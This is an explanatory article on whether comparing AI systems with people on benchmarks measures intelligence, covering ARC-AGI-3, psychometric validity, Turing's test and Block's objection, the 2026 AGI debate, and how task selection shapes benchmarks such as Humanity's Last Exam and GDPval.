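# Comparing AI with human performance as a way to measure intelligence

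## What it means to measure intelligence by comparison with people

Researchers and companies often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing its performance on a set of tasks with that of a group of people. A system that matches the group is called "human-level", and one that beats it is called "superhuman". The practice is as old as the field, and it remains the usual way to tell non-specialists how capable a machine is. People disagree about whether this comparison measures intelligence, partly because they use the same two labels for test results and for judgements about minds.

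A case from September 2026 shows the range of meanings. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the nonprofit ARC Prize reported the newly released model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public had played the games earlier, and the human figure for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, so ARC Prize wrote that on this measure it had "matched and surpassed human parity". On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt similarly spoke of "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went much further. He personally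 believes that the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine with the breadth of ability that people have, according to Axios (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

### Three claims under one label

"Astra is at human level" can mean three things. The score claim is that Astra scored as well as a particular group of people on a particular set of items, which are the individual questions or problems in a test. The ability claim is that Astra has the ability the items test. For ARC-AGI-3, this means exploring an unfamiliar setting, modelling how it works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a way to reach them. The intelligence claim is that Astra is as intelligent as a person.

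There is good evidence for the score claim, but the 96% figure comes from runs in which the software carried the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next. Astra's best overall score was 99.9% in that setup and 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize declined to make the intelligence claim. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have closed-ended goals and fixed mechanics, unlike most of the world.

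Those who do make the intelligence claim differ in how much support they give for it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined Brockman's statement and one by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "AGI has arrived". Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published by four academics in *Nature* that February, had made a fuller case. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, the four look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation in the lowest, Olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in the next, and revolutionary scientific discovery in the highest. They judged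 that the leading language models had already met the lower two.

One objection to the intelligence claim is that it has nothing definite to compare the machine with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much in ability, schooling and access to tools for "human" to be a reference point, and that there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. It adds that human competence is itself fitted to a narrow range of tasks. The objection is fair against any exact threshold but weaker against clear cases, which Chen and colleagues rely on. In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that every threshold is arbitrary but hold that people can still recognise clear examples. The objection does not apply to the score claim, because that claim specifies the people and items it covers.

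### From a task score to a claim about intelligence

Anyone who argues from test results to intelligence takes six steps. Four of them produce the score, and two carry it further.

1. **Choosing the tasks.** The tasks have to stand for something wider than themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a performance result is only as general as its task set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set.
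2. **Choosing the people.** ARC Prize did not select its players for experience with puzzles. A group of puzzle champions would have set a harder standard for the same machine.
3. **Setting the conditions.** The software around a model during a test, its harness, decides what instructions, tools and memory the model has. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra is a difference between harnesses.
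4. **Computing the score.** ARC Prize at first compared AI systems with the second-best human player on each level. It later switched to the median player, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, so that a single lucky run would no longer set the bar. A model's score can therefore change while its play stays the same.
5. **Inferring an ability.** Here the argument leaves the games behind. From low action counts, someone concludes that the system is good at exploring or planning in general.
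6. **Combining abilities.** Someone then concludes from several abilities that the system has general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers routinely treat results on a battery of benchmarks as evidence on this point, and that they do so largely without reference to the psychologists who have studied general intelligence in people.

A mistake at one step affects every later step. For example, testing more people does not make up for tasks that are too narrow.

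### The terms of measurement

Most of the vocabulary for these steps comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with testing.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A single question or problem in a test | One Olympiad problem |
| Human baseline | The scores of a stated group of people on the tasks given to the AI system | The median action count of people who completed a level |
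| Construct | An ability that no one can observe directly and that testers infer from performance | Mathematical reasoning |
| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the construct that its makers say it measures | Low, for sudoku speed as a test of intelligence |
| Norm-referenced score | A score that gives a test-taker's place within a group | Faster than 95% of players |
| Criterion-referenced score | A score that gives what a test-taker can do, whatever others can do | Can remember six two-digit numbers |

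The sudoku example is from Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*. LinkedIn tells people who finish its puzzles quickly that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The ranking may be accurate as a norm-referenced score for puzzle speed, but solving puzzles faster than other people doesn't necessarily make someone smarter than them.

"Human-level" is a norm-referenced description, which means it compares a machine with a group of people. It therefore changes when the group changes, even if the machine does not. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI benchmarks, whose human figures often come from whoever was easy to recruit. Criterion-referenced scores, which measure performance against a fixed standard, avoid this problem. But they have no common unit, so nobody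 can tell whether remembering six numbers is more or less impressive than a given level of skill at monitoring one's own thinking. For that reason, Romero and colleagues want to keep people as the reference, but to use the world's population instead of a convenient sample.

Inferring ability from a score depends on a distinction that *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws between a criterion and a construct. A criterion is anything a tester can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. (The word has a different meaning in "criterion-referenced scoring.") Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could conclude that it will also do well on the textbook, which is a modest claim that anyone with the textbook can check. One could also conclude that it has reached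 the level of human experts in mathematical reasoning, but that is a claim about a construct, and no single observation would settle it.

The further a claim goes beyond what a test directly measures, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts average about 70% on it and leading models 85 to 88%, according to figures cited by Romero and colleagues. Claiming only that a model answers such questions accurately requires showing that the items cover the three sciences fairly and that the result would hold in other settings where the claim is meant to apply. A claim that GPQA scores predict marks in doctoral qualifying exams needs data connecting the two. A claim about scientific reasoning needs still more evidence. The scores should agree with other tests of reasoning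 and not simply reflect something else, such as memorisation, and the parts of the test should relate to one another as the parts of reasoning do. In human testing, psychologists can check such things against a detailed map of how abilities relate to one another and to observable behaviour, but Salaudeen and colleagues note that no one has drawn an explicit map of that kind for AI systems.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same GPQA result can be sound evidence for a claim about answering multiple-choice questions and poor evidence for a claim about reasoning. Bean and colleagues took part in a review of more than 400 benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Without a clear definition, a claim about the ability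 can't be properly tested.

### From the imitation game to exam tables

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version with five-minute conversations. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character. In the decades between, machines were compared with people on other tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2015 image classifiers got below the human error rate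 of about 5% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Language models were later compared with people on exams. When the 57-subject test MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published the model's results on exams for people, including a score in roughly the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Researchers at Microsoft soon argued that GPT-4's performance in mathematics, coding, medicine and law showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

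Judgments of machine intelligence did not track these scores. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that machines have outdone people at narrow tasks such as complex calculation for decades without anyone calling them generally intelligent. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle, two qualities that the term "AGI" combines. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser also recalls that after computers won at chess and Go, the field changed its criteria for distinguishing people from machines so that the two would remain distinct.

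### Two ideas of intelligence

Whenever a computer did something well, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained about this pattern, now known as the "AI effect". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sides with the critics. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have helped them learn many other skills, so in a person chess is good evidence of intelligence. A chess program may play well because its programmers worked out how, or because it has had far more practice than any person could, so its skill, though real, doesn't show that it could learn other skills.

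Comparisons between AI and people draw on two ideas of intelligence. The first is skill across many tasks, as in Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of getting machines to do things for which a person would need intelligence. The second is the ability to acquire new skills, which is tested by giving a machine a task that it has never encountered and that no one prepared it for. Chollet finds both ideas in a well-known summary of some 70 definitions, which describes intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He relates them to the psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (what a person already knows how to do) and fluid intelligence (coping with new problems).

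Chen and colleagues emphasize skill. Language models need far more data than a child does, but Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage a reader quotes at Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but Chollet is concerned with how the two masters would do at a new game, where their results might differ greatly. Whether to measure skill or the ability to learn new tasks depends partly on the purpose. Chollet accepts that a task score is exactly the right measure for someone who only wants that task done.

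ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test the ability to learn, using games that are new to the player. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, reasoning that a machine might solve a game but would need much more exploration. Astra showed that this was wrong, and other companies' models followed. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Slow learning in an unfamiliar game is therefore no longer a good argument against the best systems. However, the action count starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything a model learned during training.

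## Why human performance is used as the standard

Five arguments support comparing machines with people, but only some of them are about intelligence. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do a translator's work needs to compare it with translators, but doesn't need to decide whether it is intelligent. The most disputed argument about intelligence is that people consider one another intelligent because of what they do, so a machine that does the same things should be considered intelligent too.

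### The only agreed example

Almost everyone accepts that people have general intelligence, even though there is no universally accepted definition of it. Test-makers can therefore use human performance to check their tests. If ordinary adults failed a proposed test of general intelligence, its makers would have to conclude that the test was wrong. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further and holds that the concept of intelligence itself comes from the human case.

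However, a single example is a weak basis for a general concept, because it doesn't show which of its features matter. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) treats human capabilities as a key reference point, but says that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI and that AI systems probably have processes people lack. Ben Goertzel, who promoted the idea of AGI long before companies took it up, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible.

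Human performance can serve as an example of intelligence without defining it. Someone who uses people as an example must call a machine intelligent if it matches them in the ways that matter, but need not call it unintelligent if it doesn't. The comparison can therefore support a positive verdict better than a negative one. The distinction is easy to lose. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Controlling a body is one of the things people do, so anyone who leaves it out needs to explain which human abilities count and why.

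### Decisions about work and risk

Romero and colleagues argue that human comparisons are useful in practice because they show when AI can take over tasks that people do. They add that these comparisons help policymakers and the public judge risks, because everyone has some sense of what people can and can't do. A score alone is much harder to use. According to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation. An employer can't tell from either number whether the model does better or worse than the staff who would otherwise do the work. For the same reason, the driverless-car company Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers.

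Critics answer that test scores are a poor guide to how well a system will do a job. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite analyses in which systems with high scores could reliably do only a small part of a typical job. Those analyses date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap between a test and a job is harder to dismiss. Burnell and colleagues, who want more cognitive testing, say that it cannot replace trials in the setting where a system will be used. They add that a system that books a flight in one minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both succeed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could have done himself. A comparison of scores would rate Goertzel and Astra as equal and miss the speed that made the model worth using.

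This is a good objection to comparing people and machines on exams alone, but a trial in a real office would still need to compare the machine with the people who do the job now. However, the practical argument only justifies comparing performance, not intelligence. A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars needs to know how often they crash, even if everyone agrees that the cars are unintelligent.

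### Units are conventional

Romero and colleagues defend measuring machines in units taken from people, which may seem unscientific, by arguing that familiar units began in much the same way. The metre was originally one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the freezing and boiling points of water fixed temperature scales. James Watt's horsepower let people compare the power needs of a mill and a light bulb. In each case people agreed on a reference they knew well and then worked out what they could do with the resulting scale.

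The comparisons that measurements support depend on the kind of scale. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense. A critic can accept that units are set by convention and still argue that agreeing on a unit doesn't make something a measurable quantity. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, however the metre is defined. Nobody knows how to combine one person's reasoning with another's in this way, so an agreed unit of reasoning might not measure anything.

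Temperature offers a partial answer, because people built and improved thermometers before they had a good theory of what thermometers measured. Romero and colleagues also give their units a meaning that does not require adding abilities together. Each level on their scales represents how rare success is in the world's population, so with each step up, the number of people who would succeed falls by a fixed factor. This gives the levels a clear meaning in terms of people, but it leaves open whether a harder item needs more of the same ability or a different one.

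Human performance is not a fixed standard, because it changes with schooling and culture. Romero and colleagues accept that no one has managed to make a culture-free test. They still favor comparison with people, partly because they think ranking AI models against each other is worse. Models change so fast that last year's average soon becomes meaningless. A difficulty scale based on human performance could also outlast a particular benchmark. When models get nearly everything right and researchers introduce a harder test, the old human average doesn't apply to the new items, but the scale would cover both tests.

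### Whether the same things are hard

A common scale for people and machines only works if roughly the same problems are difficult for both. Otherwise, a machine might solve problems that are hard for people but fail at ones that are easy for them, and its level on the scale would not predict which other problems it could solve.

The main evidence in favour comes from a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which used simple tasks with adjustable difficulty, such as addition and anagrams. As Romero and colleagues summarise it, models' success was correlated with the measures of difficulty and followed a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that psychologists commonly use for human test-takers. In its simplest form, the probability of success is

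P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the difficulty of the item, a is the difficulty at which the test-taker succeeds half the time, and k sets how sharply success falls off. With k = 1, a test-taker gets 88% of items that are two units easier than a, and 12% of those that are two units harder. Where the curve fits, the single number a gives a useful summary of what a system can do. The evaluation group METR found a similar curve when it measured difficulty by how long a task takes people.

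The result depends on choosing a good measure of difficulty, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on the system. Longer sums are harder for anyone who can slip at each step, but a pocket calculator adds eight-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. Language models also sometimes depart from the human pattern. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical questions in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unreliable after small changes to the material. A doctor would presumably have had more trouble with the missing information.

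Newer results suggest that what is hard for people only partly matches what is hard for AI. Burnell and colleagues still say that every evaluation should include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-type puzzles were the standard example, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened it considerably. Romero and colleagues found a different mismatch when they put several abilities on human scales, where current AI stood higher in knowledge than in the other abilities. A question about an obscure fact is therefore easier for a model than a difficult reasoning question that equally few people can answer. This favours a separate human scale for each ability over one scale for all of them.

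### Crediting machines on their behaviour

Turing made the argument from behaviour in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, yet we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared his game to an oral exam, which tests whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it by heart. In his example, an examiner asks a machine why its sonnet does not compare someone to a winter's day, and the machine says that nobody would want that. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would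 dismiss a machine that could keep this up.

Turing did not require machines to think as people do. He recognised that a machine might lose the imitation game because its thinking was very different from a person's. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not worry anyone if a machine wins. The test can therefore support the claim that a machine thinks, but does little to rule it out. A machine might even have to hide its strengths, since quick and perfect arithmetic would give it away. In Turing's sample dialogue, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is too low by 100.

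The best-known objection to Turing's test is that a machine could pass it without thinking at all. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) first removes a weakness in the test, its reliance on a human judge, who can easily be fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, was so convincing that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore considers defining intelligence without a judge, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

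Block then imagines programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine fits the definition, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He adds that if Martians behaved like us but processed information very differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out only certain kinds of process.

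Nobody could build such a table. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argues that a definition has to hold for every conceivable case, including cases that are physically impossible. Someone could amend the definition to say that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. That would place a condition on what happens inside the machine, and Block's point is that a definition of intelligence needs such a condition. Ben-Yami's 2005 paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes.

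Block's argument is strong against defining intelligence as behaviour, but weaker against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because no real machine can store a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour about anything at all must therefore be doing more than looking up whole conversations. A machine could still pass a benchmark by lookup, however, because a few thousand questions and answers would fit into a very small table.

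### The 2026 dispute

Chen and colleagues revived Turing's argument in their *Nature* comment of February 2026. They wrote that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check for understanding, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. They also rejected several extra requirements. They argued that a system need not set its own goals, because an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent, and that it need not have a body, because an alien who communicated by radio could be intelligent without one.

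Others had reached similar conclusions. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that the important word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general", because earlier AI systems each served one purpose and language models do not. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because predicting text requires wide knowledge of the world and leads to an open-ended range of tasks. Duraisamy (2026) praised the *Nature* comment in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, using "jagged" in the title to concede that the intelligence is uneven.

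Some of the replies concern what "general" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who published a short version of their reply in *Nature*, say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks does not establish it. They also play down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the proofs recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were just obscure. A newer result may weaken that part of their case. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society noted that month that the proof had not yet been independently checked, and warned against crediting Astra with what a different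 model had produced.

The evidence about process is stronger. In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, and they answered confidently in cases where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Anyone who saw only the verdicts would have overestimated how similar the two were. The researchers could still detect the difference from behaviour, but they had to look at more than the verdicts.

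In Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses Block's table to argue that where an answer came from is itself evidence. A shopper can usually recognize real fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that someone has been stocking the shop with imitations. Likewise, fluent answers are good evidence of intelligence in a person, whose brain is known to work much as other people's do, but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce them. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from machines, but it doesn't settle whether they are intelligent. Block himself says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own. Language models learn from text, and nobody wrote their replies in advance, so they are not simply a smaller version of his table.

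Vannacci draws a stricter conclusion from the same difference. He argues that engineers know a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains its behaviour without assuming that it understands. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not explain. It is hard to see how anything could pass this test. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day fully explained how the brain produces speech.

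*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), published in October, was the most sweeping reply. It argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also argues that audits of benchmarks have seriously undermined the case based on rising scores. The impossibility argument depends on the premise that engineers must be able to model intelligence to produce it. Turing deliberately left that question open in 1950 by allowing machines into his game even if their builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

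## How the choice of tasks shapes the result

Choosing the tasks is the first of the six steps from a score to a claim about intelligence, and this choice alone can determine whether a machine scores higher or lower than people. Suppose a test has two types of item. An AI system gets 95% of type A and 50% of type B right, while people get 70% and 90%. Which of them scores higher overall depends on how many items of each type the test-maker includes.

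| | Type A | Type B | Total if 80% of items are type A | Total if 20% of items are type A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95 | 50 | 86 | 59 |
| People | 70 | 90 | 74 | 86 |

Suppose an AI system scores 95 on type A items and 50 on the rest, while people score 70 and 90. If w is the share of type A items, the system's total is 95w + 50(1 − w) and people's total is 70w + 90(1 − w). The totals are equal when w is 8/13, or about 62%. A test-maker who uses a larger share of type A items will accurately report that the system is superhuman, and one who uses a smaller share will accurately report that it is below human level.

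The mix of tasks can change the winner only because the AI system and the humans are each better at something. If the AI system were better at both types of task, it would win with any mix, although the mix would still affect the size of its lead. An employer can find the right mix for a particular job by looking at how staff spend their time, but nobody has a comparable way to find the right mix for intelligence.

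A single average makes it easy to overlook the mix of tasks behind it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites experiments in which averaging hid models' weaknesses in subjects that made up only a small part of a benchmark. It also cites an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. A model that knew little about the rest of the world could do well on such a dataset and appear to have broad factual knowledge.

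### Selecting items by who gets them wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions on subjects from hummingbird tendons to Biblical Hebrew syllables. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models were scoring over 90% on older exams such as MMLU. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

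To build *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first put each proposed question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and human reviewers picked the final set from these.

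This procedure guaranteed low scores at first. A model that can answer 90% of the questions experts might write would score close to zero on an exam made up only of questions it had already failed, and so would a model that can answer 20%. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The scores were above zero partly because a model's answers vary between attempts, so it sometimes answered correctly by luck a question it had missed before.

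Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design" but also present them as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts. There may well have been a gap, but the scores could not show how large it was, because the organisers had picked questions that their writers could answer and the models could not.

Later scores are more informative because the organisers had fixed the questions before the newer models came out. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports a top score of 38.3% in January 2026, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% in mid-February. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5%, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard.

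Riemer and Peter think that this rise only shows that models have got better at the kind of question in the exam, because developers treat the benchmark as a target. Contamination (the presence of test items in training data) could also have raised scores, since the questions are public, although the organisers keep a private set to check for it. The total score can also mislead, because mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. A model that gained 50 percentage points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere would still gain about 20 points overall, which might be mistaken for progress across all the subjects.

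Other test-makers keep only items that people find easy. In HellaSwag, a 2019 benchmark by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, the test-taker chooses the most sensible way to continue a description of an everyday event. The researchers had a language model write wrong endings, used other models to select those that fooled machines, then had people check the items. People scored over 95% and the best models under 48%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3%. ARC-AGI-3 likewise consists of games that members of the public can complete.

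Both methods look for tasks on which people still beat machines. This partly explains why models often do very badly on a new test and then master it within a few years. Such tests are useful for tracking progress, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is best. But they are a poor guide to how machines compare with people overall, because their makers deliberately leave out whatever machines can already do.

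### Tasks that hardly anyone tests

Language models beat people early on at next-token prediction, the task they learn from. A token is a word or part of a word, and during training a model repeatedly predicts the next one in a vast amount of text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments and found that people were consistently worse at this task than even relatively small models. But hardly anyone called those models superhuman, because they were still poor at things people cared about, such as answering questions and writing programs.

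Human interests shape what goes into a test. Someone turning the sentence "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" into a quiz question would blank out "Nairobi" or "Kenya" to test the fact worth knowing. Training also scores a model on how well it predicts "is" and "of". Most of what a model learns to predict would never appear in a quiz, such as whether a particular writer is about to use a comma. Benchmarks therefore cover only a small part of what models can predict, the part where people have the most knowledge and practice.

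Leaving next-token prediction out of a comparison matters little for practical purposes, since an employer looking for a translator doesn't care how well a model does it. But anyone making a claim about intelligence in general needs a reason to leave out a task that machines win. Test-makers include holding conversations and reading diagrams, though people have had years of practice at both. Excluding next-token prediction because models have practised it on billions of words, and people never have, would therefore bias the choice of tasks in people's favour.

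### Whether any benchmark can stand for general ability

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that these problems can't be solved with a benchmark that covers everything important, because no such benchmark is possible. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms have themes that are either oddly specific, such as carrots, or vague, such as tall things. Grover finally opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

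Raji and colleagues point out that someone has to collect a benchmark's data for some purpose and decide what belongs in it, so it always reflects a limited point of view. Their main examples are ImageNet and the GLUE set of language tasks, which researchers had treated as measures of general progress in vision and language understanding. They accept that a benchmark can be useful for a well-defined task, but they object to treating a high score as evidence of general ability, because no finite dataset can contain everything that such an ability would cover.

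A finite sample can still be useful. A pollster can estimate a country's views from a thousand people because the country has a definite population and the pollster can choose people from it at random. But there is no list of all cognitive tasks, and it isn't clear how to count them. Adding two-digit numbers could be one task or thousands. This is a serious problem for measuring general ability, but much less of one for measuring a narrow skill whose tasks can be listed. It would also matter less if scores on different tasks were so closely correlated that almost any broad selection ranked test-takers in the same order.

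Even when benchmark-makers have a narrower aim, they often choose items without much care. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% included any items chosen at random from a defined range.

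Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave evidence of construct validity. That may be an overestimate, because the count included papers whose authors merely suggested that their design better reflected what users wanted. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple for people, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

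The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When they coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also stopped at 2024, so it doesn't cover newer benchmarks. Still, weak benchmarks can have consequences outside research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks.

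### Whether test tasks represent real work

Paid work is easier to sample than intelligence, because there are records of what people do and how much they earn. Two benchmarks from 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both sample paid work, but their results are very different. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score in February 2026 was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both figures are the share of tasks on which judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a professional's.

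OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total earnings, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital, which gave them 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment.

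Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked the finished products, which were unlabeled. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The judges agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with individual projects. They paid freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for samples of past work, including the brief, the input files and the finished product, and added some digital work from elsewhere, for a total of 240 projects. They excluded physical work, work that required contact with other people, work whose success would take a long time to judge, and work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming.

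In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's product and whether it met the brief as well as the freelancer's did. They reached their judgments with 94.4% agreement.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
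| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical products | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest best score against professionals | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

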